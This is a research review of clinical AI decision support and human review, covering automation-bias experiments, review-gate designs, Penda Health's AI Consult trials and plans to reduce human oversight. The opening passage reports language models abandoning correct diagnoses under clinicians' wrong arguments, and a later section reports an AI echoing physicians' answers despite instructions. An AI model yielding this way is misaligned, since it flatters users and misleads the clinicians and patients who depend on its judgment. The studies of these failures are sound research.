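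Models that resisted clinicians' bad arguments often resisted their good ones too. GPT-4o always changed a wrong answer when a clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also gave up a correct answer 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length gave up a correct answer only about 6% or 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. These percentages may not apply to clinical intake today, because newer models have replaced all of these and the cases were much harder than most intake decisions.

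The finding matters for any intake AI that reads a nurse's notes. If she writes "probably anxiety" and the AI then recommends a low urgency level, she may only be agreeing with her own guess when she confirms it. A developer who trained on that confirmation would count her opinion twice. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before the clinician gives hers, at least with models that conform easily. They also found that adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy in three models while keeping the benefit of expert input. An intake service could keep the patient's answers and measurements separate from the nurse's impression, and log which of these the AI had received before it chose a level.

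## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong AI advice

Lopez and colleagues gave AI models a clinician's flawed reasoning. Other researchers have given clinicians wrong advice from an AI. These researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often clinicians reject it, which they couldn't do from a log of overrides. Their results differ widely, partly because only some recorded what the clinicians would have decided without the advice.

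### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
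|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are large, but they don't measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the radiologists rated every mammogram with a suggestion in view. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly alone, right suggestions raised their score by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, right suggestions raised it by about 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave all the radiologists a good reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of such harm, including this experiment, doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

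Another mammography experiment included the missing comparison with unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The AI was wrong on 28 of the cases, missing the cancer in 14 and raising a false alarm in the other 14. When the AI missed the cancer, readers made more errors of omission with it than without it. Their median sensitivity in those cases, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

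False alarms didn't have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had marked, up from 21% without it. They may have become more reluctant to flag anyone in the second round, which would have led them to clear more healthy women and find fewer cancers. Since everyone read without the AI first, this could explain some of the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Eye tracking also showed slightly less scrutiny of the cancers that the AI had missed, at 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. This change was small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

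### Planted errors in a language model's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the six vignettes.

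Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes where both received unchanged advice, the second group must have been right on about 62% of the vignettes with planted errors. They would then have ignored or rejected the wrong advice more often than they followed it.

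The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that these physicians would have done better with no advice. It also had no group without the training, which may have prevented many errors even though it didn't prevent them all.

### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Recording each clinician's answer before she sees the AI's makes it possible to measure two separate skills:

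- Relative AI reliance, or adoption for short, covers the cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance, or resistance, covers the cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her answer.

A clinician who always recognised the better answer would score 100% for both adoption and resistance, while one who accepted all the AI's advice would score 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance.

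*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used these measures with 223 dermatologists, most recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a sliding scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers made the AI's rating wrong for five of the images (21%) and told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80% accurate.

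The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI's advice, and this under-reliance led to far more errors than automation bias did. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 10% of the time (adoption) and kept the wrong answer 1,245 times. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept it 85.6% of the time (resistance) and gave it up 82 times. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Following every suggestion would have raised it to 79%.

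The scoring made adoption look somewhat lower than it was. Küper and colleagues counted any final rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion was not counted as adopting the advice, despite this large change. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, so its influence was small. Those who trusted the AI more had higher adoption and lower resistance, which suggests that simply encouraging trust would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

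### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that shows its sources. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook. If it rates the results as insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to a total of three searches. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model, which answers the question and cites the passages it used.

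Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. A physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and rated whether each cited passage supported it. She was instructed to judge this separately from whether she thought the answer was correct. Finally, she kept or changed her own answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

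The wrong answers were the model's own, as the researchers planted no errors. The published counts imply CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Adoption was 64.3% and resistance 64.6%, but both depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

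| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

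A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. At intake, for example, an AI might rate a 25-year-old's chest pain as not urgent and cite a guideline stating that chest pain in young adults is usually harmless. The citation would be accurate and relevant, but it wouldn't show that this patient can wait.

It was still reasonable for the physicians to use the citations as a guide. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the rest. When physicians saw apparent support, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 93 times, about six times as often as they abandoned a right answer. They were arguably too cautious when they saw no support. In 75 of those cases, only one of CORA and the physician was right, and it was CORA in 50 of them.

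The physicians would have been more accurate overall, at 87.5%, if they had accepted every AI answer. A reviewer who did that would catch none of the AI's errors, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a review gate works. Chanda and colleagues recommend separately reporting cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, and especially those where the AI is wrong.

The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the deference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously, whatever their instructions. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the citations or show any answers without them. The resistance rates are also based on only 48 decisions. The 34.8% rate is compatible with a true rate of 17% to 53%, and the 92% rate with 79% to 100%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference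 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The experiment also used only questions for which CORA classified the material it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

### Clinicians who would have been wrong anyway

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have made the mistake independently. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases from tissue images, once with the AI and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), which works out to 15 cases, each read by all eight.

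In 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's. That figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist was also wrong when reading the case without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong. The AI and the pathologists tended to fail on the same cases. Without the AI, the pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of all readings, but in at least two-thirds of those where the AI was wrong.

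The figure of 12 is less reassuring as a share of the diagnoses the pathologists got right without the AI. They ended with the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings. Even if they had been right without the AI in all 26, they lost 12 of 38 right diagnoses, or nearly a third. However, a pathologist may judge a difficult slide differently after a month for reasons unrelated to AI. Across the trial, right diagnoses became wrong in 32 readings, and 20 of those did not involve adopting an AI error.

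The total harm was small because the AI was rarely wrong. The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, but the developers were testing their own model, and the pathologists all came from one hospital.

The counts from three of the experiments can be broken down in the same way:

| Decisions made with wrong AI advice | Küper and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
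| Total | 1,115 | 92 | 120 |
| Final answer right | 490 (44%) | 31 (34%) | 26 (22%) |
| Right without the AI, wrong with it | 82 (7%) | 17 (18%) | 12 (10%) |
| Wrong with and without the AI | 543 (49%) | 44 (48%) | 81 (68%) |

The lung column adds up to 119 because one pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong in a different way from the AI's.

The share of right final answers when the AI is wrong is close to the catch rate in the clinic example, and it can be far lower than resistance. The dermatologists in Küper's study resisted wrong advice 86% of the time but were right in only 44% of the cases where the AI was wrong, because their initial answers had often been wrong. Warning reviewers about automation bias would do little in such cases. Reviewers would need more skill, or information that the AI lacked.

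### Nurses who trusted wrong advice less but often accepted it

Nurses do much of the sorting at intake, but the experiments above mostly tested doctors. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, who were recruited through a paid online panel and reported their own occupations. Each participant read 21 vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation presented as an AI's, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it had been right and won or lost ten points.

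Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16.5%). Half of the participants had only 45 seconds for each vignette, and the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. Without those 50, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the right ones.

On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, even before learning which were which. Those who accepted a wrong recommendation may still have trusted it, because the averages include the ratings of those who rejected it. For example, if half of the nurses rate a wrong recommendation 6 and accept it, while the other half rate it 3 and reject it, the average rating is 4.5, even though every nurse who accepted the advice trusted it.

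The participants didn't record their own answers first, so nobody knows how many of the 374 acceptances were mistakes they would have made anyway. They also had to judge diagnoses and treatments, and the researchers say they weren't testing whether the participants could diagnose or prescribe independently. Nurses might do better at judging urgency, which triage nurses do every day.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest that Küper's dermatologists accepted less advice because they were specialists judging images. The form of the answer may also matter, because the dermatologists had already given their own rating and could adjust it slightly, whereas the nurses could only accept or reject someone else's answer.

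### How much experience protects

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated more mammograms correctly than inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Some of their advantage may have come from skill at reading mammograms rather than scepticism of the AI. But they also followed the AI less when it suggested too high a category, with an average bias score of 1.2, compared with 4.0 for the inexperienced group.

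Experience made little difference among the dermatologists. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, which lowered adoption and raised resistance by roughly a tenth of a percentage point per year of experience. Dermatologists with five years' experience or less gained no more from the AI than the others did. In the nurse-led sample, the trust ratings of participants with more than ten years' experience differed more between right and wrong advice, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

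Inexperienced clinicians can also gain the most when the AI is usually right. In the lung pathology trial, the four junior pathologists improved by 12.5 percentage points and the four senior ones by 4.4. An intake service that had only senior nurses review the AI's classifications might therefore catch more errors but deprive junior nurses of helpful advice.

### From an experiment to a busy intake desk

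None of these experiments showed triage nurses wrong acuity levels at work. The AI's error rate ranged from 2.3% in the lung trial to 52% in the nurse pilot, and the same pattern of overrides can reduce errors at one rate and add them at another. Nurses in the pilot rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones, which reduced errors from 748 to 486. At the invented clinic, where the AI is wrong in 800 of 10,000 intakes, reviewers who rejected advice at the same rates would catch 400 errors but needlessly override about 1,515 correct classifications, leaving about 1,915 errors instead of 800.

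Real reviewers probably wouldn't behave that way. A nurse who seldom sees a wrong level has less reason to reject one, so she would make fewer needless overrides. She would probably also catch a smaller share of the wrong levels, because of the prevalence effect described earlier. The pilot's participants also learned after every case whether the AI had been right, which a triage nurse may never find out. A catch rate measured with many planted errors and immediate feedback is therefore probably higher than the rate in everyday work.

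The kind of error also matters. Küper and colleagues chose at random which images the AI would get wrong, whereas real models tend to fail on difficult cases, where a reviewer is less likely to notice the error. Chanda's and Guo's experiments are more realistic in this respect because they used the models' own mistakes.

Studies that use vignettes may underestimate how well clinicians catch wrong AI advice. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of language models that support diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. The clinician and the AI then have the same facts. The triage nurse in the opening example couldn't have noticed her patient's confusion from a vignette that didn't mention it. Tests with medical images have the same limitation, since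 a radiologist can't get more information from an image by asking questions.

Triage nurses in China, however, have three to five minutes to gather a patient's information and assign a triage level, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Qazi's physicians averaged twelve and a half minutes per vignette, with the information already in front of them and no patients waiting.

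*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot called PreA assisted physicians' consultations. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. The result gives some reassurance, but the notes could also look alike because PreA wrote much the same things a physician would have written, and the comparison didn't measure how physicians responded when PreA was wrong.

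*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a design that would suit intake better. Thirty-five physicians and advanced practice providers worked through 12 simulated emergencies. A voiceover supplied the facts gradually, and in the cases with AI support, a screen displayed them as they came in. Three cases had no AI support, three had an AI summary, and six had a summary and recommendations. Each participant received nine right recommendations and three wrong ones.

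A triage version could use actors as patients, the AI's past mistakes and some cases without AI advice. Keeping the error rate at a realistic 8% would be expensive, because a nurse who saw 25 simulated patients would get only two wrong triage levels from the AI, and 50 nurses would produce only 100 decisions about wrong advice. Adding more errors would make the experiment affordable but give nurses more reason to distrust the AI than they would have at work.

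## Experiments that change how the reviewer sees the AI's answer

A hospital has little control over which patients its AI gets wrong, but it can decide when and how the reviewer sees the AI's answer. It can hide the answer until the reviewer has given their own, word it as a warning instead of an instruction, or add an explanation. A good change would make reviewers less likely to follow wrong advice without making them ignore correct advice. Few experiments have measured both effects.

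### Before or after the clinician's own answer

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The physicians had help from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a colleague.

Twenty-seven of the physicians pasted the case into the AI and read its five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case together with their answer. The AI gave its own analysis and a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a comment on each diagnosis. The physician then had to keep or revise her answer.

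| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% | not reported separately |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

The 75% is the second group's score before they saw the AI's analysis. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.

Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did without it, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. The AI-first group was also 57 seconds faster per case, but that difference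 wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

That doesn't mean a triage nurse should see the AI's level first. This AI was considerably better than the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so physicians usually did better when it influenced them. Answering before seeing the advice is supposed to help when the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases can't show whether it did.

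Having physicians answer before they see the AI's analysis produces a better record, because their first and final answers can be compared. In the second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the analysis and fell in 12. These changes can't be counted for the AI-first group, because those physicians recorded no earlier answer. KATE AI has the nurse choose first, which allows the same kind of record at a triage desk.

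In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice, but they also did not use many of the AI's right answers. Doctors with AI help listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

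In an essay for *Time*, Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University study of software for finding swelling and small bleeds on brain scans. The software helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms, so the researchers advised radiologists to read the scan carefully before using it. This advice is sensible, but false alarms alone don't show that reading first would prevent the mistakes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. This supports having the clinician make her own assessment, but doesn't show when she should see the AI's.

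When the physician answers first, her answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues told the AI to disregard the physician's answer, but its list still included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where she answered first, compared with 3% where the AI answered first. The samples had only 29 cases each, and 3% is surprisingly low given that the physicians in that group had already read the AI's list. Still, the finding fits Lopez and colleagues' evidence that models copy clinicians' mistakes, and withholding the clinician's opinion from the AI would take none of her time.

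Participants in the trial spent the extra minute writing diagnoses with evidence for and against each. A triage nurse has to choose a level anyway, so entering it before seeing the AI's level would probably take her very little extra time.

A more radical option is to show the AI's answer only sometimes. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and its uncertain advice made radiologists worse. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. An intake service that did this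 would get no overrides from the AI's confident cases, so it could find confident mistakes only by auditing those cases. It would also need an AI whose confidence predicts its accuracy, and AMIE's confidence did not do so in the Boston study.

### Instructions, warnings and explanations

Two older experiments tested different ways of wording and explaining advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Hammaad Adam, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men having a mental health emergency, then choose whether to send medical help or call the police.

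Without AI advice, participants' choices showed no bias by the man's race or religion. Others received advice from a deliberately biased AI that recommended calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Their decisions became biased too when the advice was worded as an instruction, but stayed close to those made without AI advice when the AI only flagged a risk of violence.

The equivalent at intake would be to show the nurse "possible sepsis" instead of "assign level 2". She would then have to work out the level herself, which is probably why such a flag has less influence. But a correct flag might lose influence too. The log would also contain no AI level to override, so the hospital would find it harder to tell when she disagreed.

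Showing reviewers the reasons for an AI's answer, so that they can spot bad ones, did little to protect them from its errors in a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues. The study asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A systematically biased model, which for example over-diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, the loss was 9.1 points, and the difference could have been chance.

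Language models can now give explanations in sentences, which makes heat maps look dated but may make the problem worse. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. The dermatology physicians in the CORA experiment likewise deferred more to the AI when a citation seemed to support its answer.

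An explanation is most likely to help when the reviewer can check it against something other than the AI. If the screen shows "level 3: oxygen saturation not recorded", the nurse can look at the monitor. If it shows "level 3: presentation consistent with a mild viral illness", she has little to check, and the explanation may only make the level more convincing.

### AI Consult: the clinician writes first and the AI objects

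At Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers make the decisions and software called AI Consult checks them, which reverses the usual arrangement. The officers have three years' training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

When the clinician completes and leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical concerns, opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. An earlier version required clinicians to ask for feedback,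 and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

An objection can prompt the clinician to go back to the patient, which a suggested answer might not do. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credited AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day. This is a single, favourable story, but it shows how such an alert can lead to information that neither the clinician nor the AI had at first.

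Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main part of the study, from March, visits with AI Consult had 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The paper's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

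The raters were evidently strict, and they often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

The colours were informative, but green was not very reassuring. Raters found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the last check of the treatment was red, and in 33.6% where it was green. A clinician who took the green tick as approval would have been wrong about a third of the time by the raters' standard. The danger is the same as with omission errors, except that the clinician is reassured by a tick rather than by the absence of an alert.

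### What the unresolved red alerts showed

Penda's main measure of the rollout was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. It is similar to an override rate, since it includes visits in which clinicians kept their decision despite a red alert. Penda also ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access, so it could compare this rate with the rate when clinicians didn't see the alerts, which ordinary override logs don't allow.

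In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians might not have seen or read the alerts, or might have disagreed with them. Penda's reviewers read the red alerts and found them generally sound, which made disagreement a less likely explanation for most of the cases.

Much of the trouble was practical. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the software had slowed down because so many people were using it, so engineers cut its average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when an alert was of little use, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also showed each clinician how her left-in-red rate compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% for clinicians with the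 tool and stayed at about 40% for the others.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, but hardly changed in the other group.

Penda's approach is a good model for investigating a gate, but the left-in-red rate would be risky as a permanent target. One clinician complained that AI Consult kept flagging injections as red even after they had documented that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. In such a case, a clinician can improve the rate only by changing a reasonable treatment or by rewording the notes until the red alert clears. Penda had at least checked the quality of the alerts before pressing people to follow them.

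The rollout also showed why a gate has to log what appeared on the screen. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Early in the rollout, when this happened, red alerts didn't appear reliably and the software didn't yet record acknowledgements, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

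### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

In a further trial from April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a serious diagnosis missed. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the difference could have been due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

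Expert reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. But AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and reviewers who see only the notes may mistake better writing for better care. The trial doesn't prove that this happened, because it was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures and could have missed a smaller reduction.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice, because there were only 232 refusals in total. A log that recorded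 only "accepted" or "overridden" would not show that most of these responses were unjustified.

Writing their notes first didn't reliably protect clinicians from harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using the earlier version. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of visits. In 118 records, the changes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft.

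*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that nearly half of the harmful recommendations concerned unsuitable medicines, and that follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. Some of the 67 may have matched what the clinician had already planned.

Penda's quality team had earlier rated 99 of the first version's responses and found none harmful. If 7.8% of that version's responses had been harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have used different standards or seen rather different cases, so a clinic shouldn't rely only on an audit by its own team.

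An experiment at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, avoided the problem of judging care from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined each patient separately and provided the actual treatment. For 491 patients, the physician also compared the two plans without knowing which had been revised.

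The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Following one was about as likely to move the plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought the plan closer to the physician's. They had written their own plan first, and their trainers had warned them that the feedback might be wrong, but they still lacked the knowledge to tell good advice from bad.

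### Compulsory reasons, extra steps and planted errors

A gate can also make the reviewer do more before she continues. Yang and Ha's proposed framework would require a reason for dismissing high-risk content, but they haven't tested this with clinicians. The Saudi hospitals that required a reason for every override got mostly useless ones. Requiring a reason only for disagreement also makes agreeing quicker, which could increase deference to the AI. If the nurse has to enter her own level first, she has to make an effort whether or not she ends up agreeing.

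AI Consult requires clinicians to click to acknowledge a red alert, but doesn't ask for a reason. It then checks whether the problem remains in the revised record, which shows what the clinician did but not why. In testing, Penda found that acknowledging one alert made the software check the clinician's unfinished notes, which set off another alert. Engineers removed that trigger, and Penda relaxed the rule for incomplete histories because it produced too many red alerts.

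*From model failure to system harm* recommends testing reviewers with known errors, but neither Everett's trial nor the Penda studies did this. Planting errors would be easiest in a queue like g-AMIE's, where the reviewer works from a transcript and no real patient has to be waiting for the answer. Planted errors might also keep reviewers more alert by making errors more common, but the measured catch rate would then overestimate the rate in ordinary work. A reviewer who caught 24 of 40 planted errors would have an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a plausible range of about 45% to 74%, and the test would take as much time as reviewing 40 real patients.

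| Design choice | Intended effect | Evidence | Cost in clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers before seeing the AI's answer | Less deference, and a record of her own judgement | Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score; they didn't test planted errors | 57 seconds more per case, not significant; probably much less for an acuity level |
| AI answers without seeing the clinician's opinion | Keeps the AI from echoing her | Everett and colleagues found that the AI often repeated physicians' diagnoses | None |
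| AI advice shown only when the clinician is unsure | Help where it is most useful | Proposal in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* | Could save time |
| Warning instead of an instruction | Less influence from biased advice | Supported by Hammaad Adam and colleagues' hotline experiment | Unknown; the nurse must work out the level herself |
| Explanation of the AI's answer | Helps the reviewer spot bad reasoning | Heat maps gave no significant protection in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment | Reading time |
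| AI checks the clinician's draft and interrupts for serious concerns | Catches the clinician's errors and leaves her in charge | Fewer rated errors in Korom and colleagues; no significant fall in treatment failure in the later trial | 3.4 minutes more per visit in the first study; the median was 11 minutes in both groups in the trial |
| Compulsory reason for an override | Makes the reviewer think and explains the disagreement | Often produced meaningless reasons for medication alerts | A few seconds per override |
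| Planted errors | Measure the catch rate and keep reviewers alert | Recommended, but not tested in these trials | One full review for each planted case |

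## Reducing human review: skin referrals in England and prescriptions in Utah

If reviewers seem to add little to an AI's answers, a service may decide to stop using them. Hospitals in England use software called DERM to discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer before any dermatologist has reviewed the case. Utah has agreed with the company Doctronic on a schedule for withdrawing physicians from the review of an AI's prescription renewals. The agreement doesn't cover intake, but it is useful here because it states how many patients physicians must review before the AI may act alone. In both places, the main argument for reducing review is the results from cases that were reviewed.

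### How DERM sorts a referral

Skin Analytics, a London company, makes DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). When a GP urgently refers an adult with a suspicious mole or patch of skin, staff photograph it using a smartphone with a magnifying lens. DERM classifies the lesion by type, such as melanoma or benign, and assigns the most serious type if it detects features of more than one. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway aren't eligible for DERM, for example because they are on the palms or soles or hidden by hair.

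An NHS dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes two ways to handle the rest. A clinician can check each benign result before the patient leaves the urgent pathway, which NICE calls a "second read". Or the service can discharge the patient on DERM's result alone, with advice on when to seek help again. The second read covers only benign results, where an error by DERM could send a patient with cancer home.

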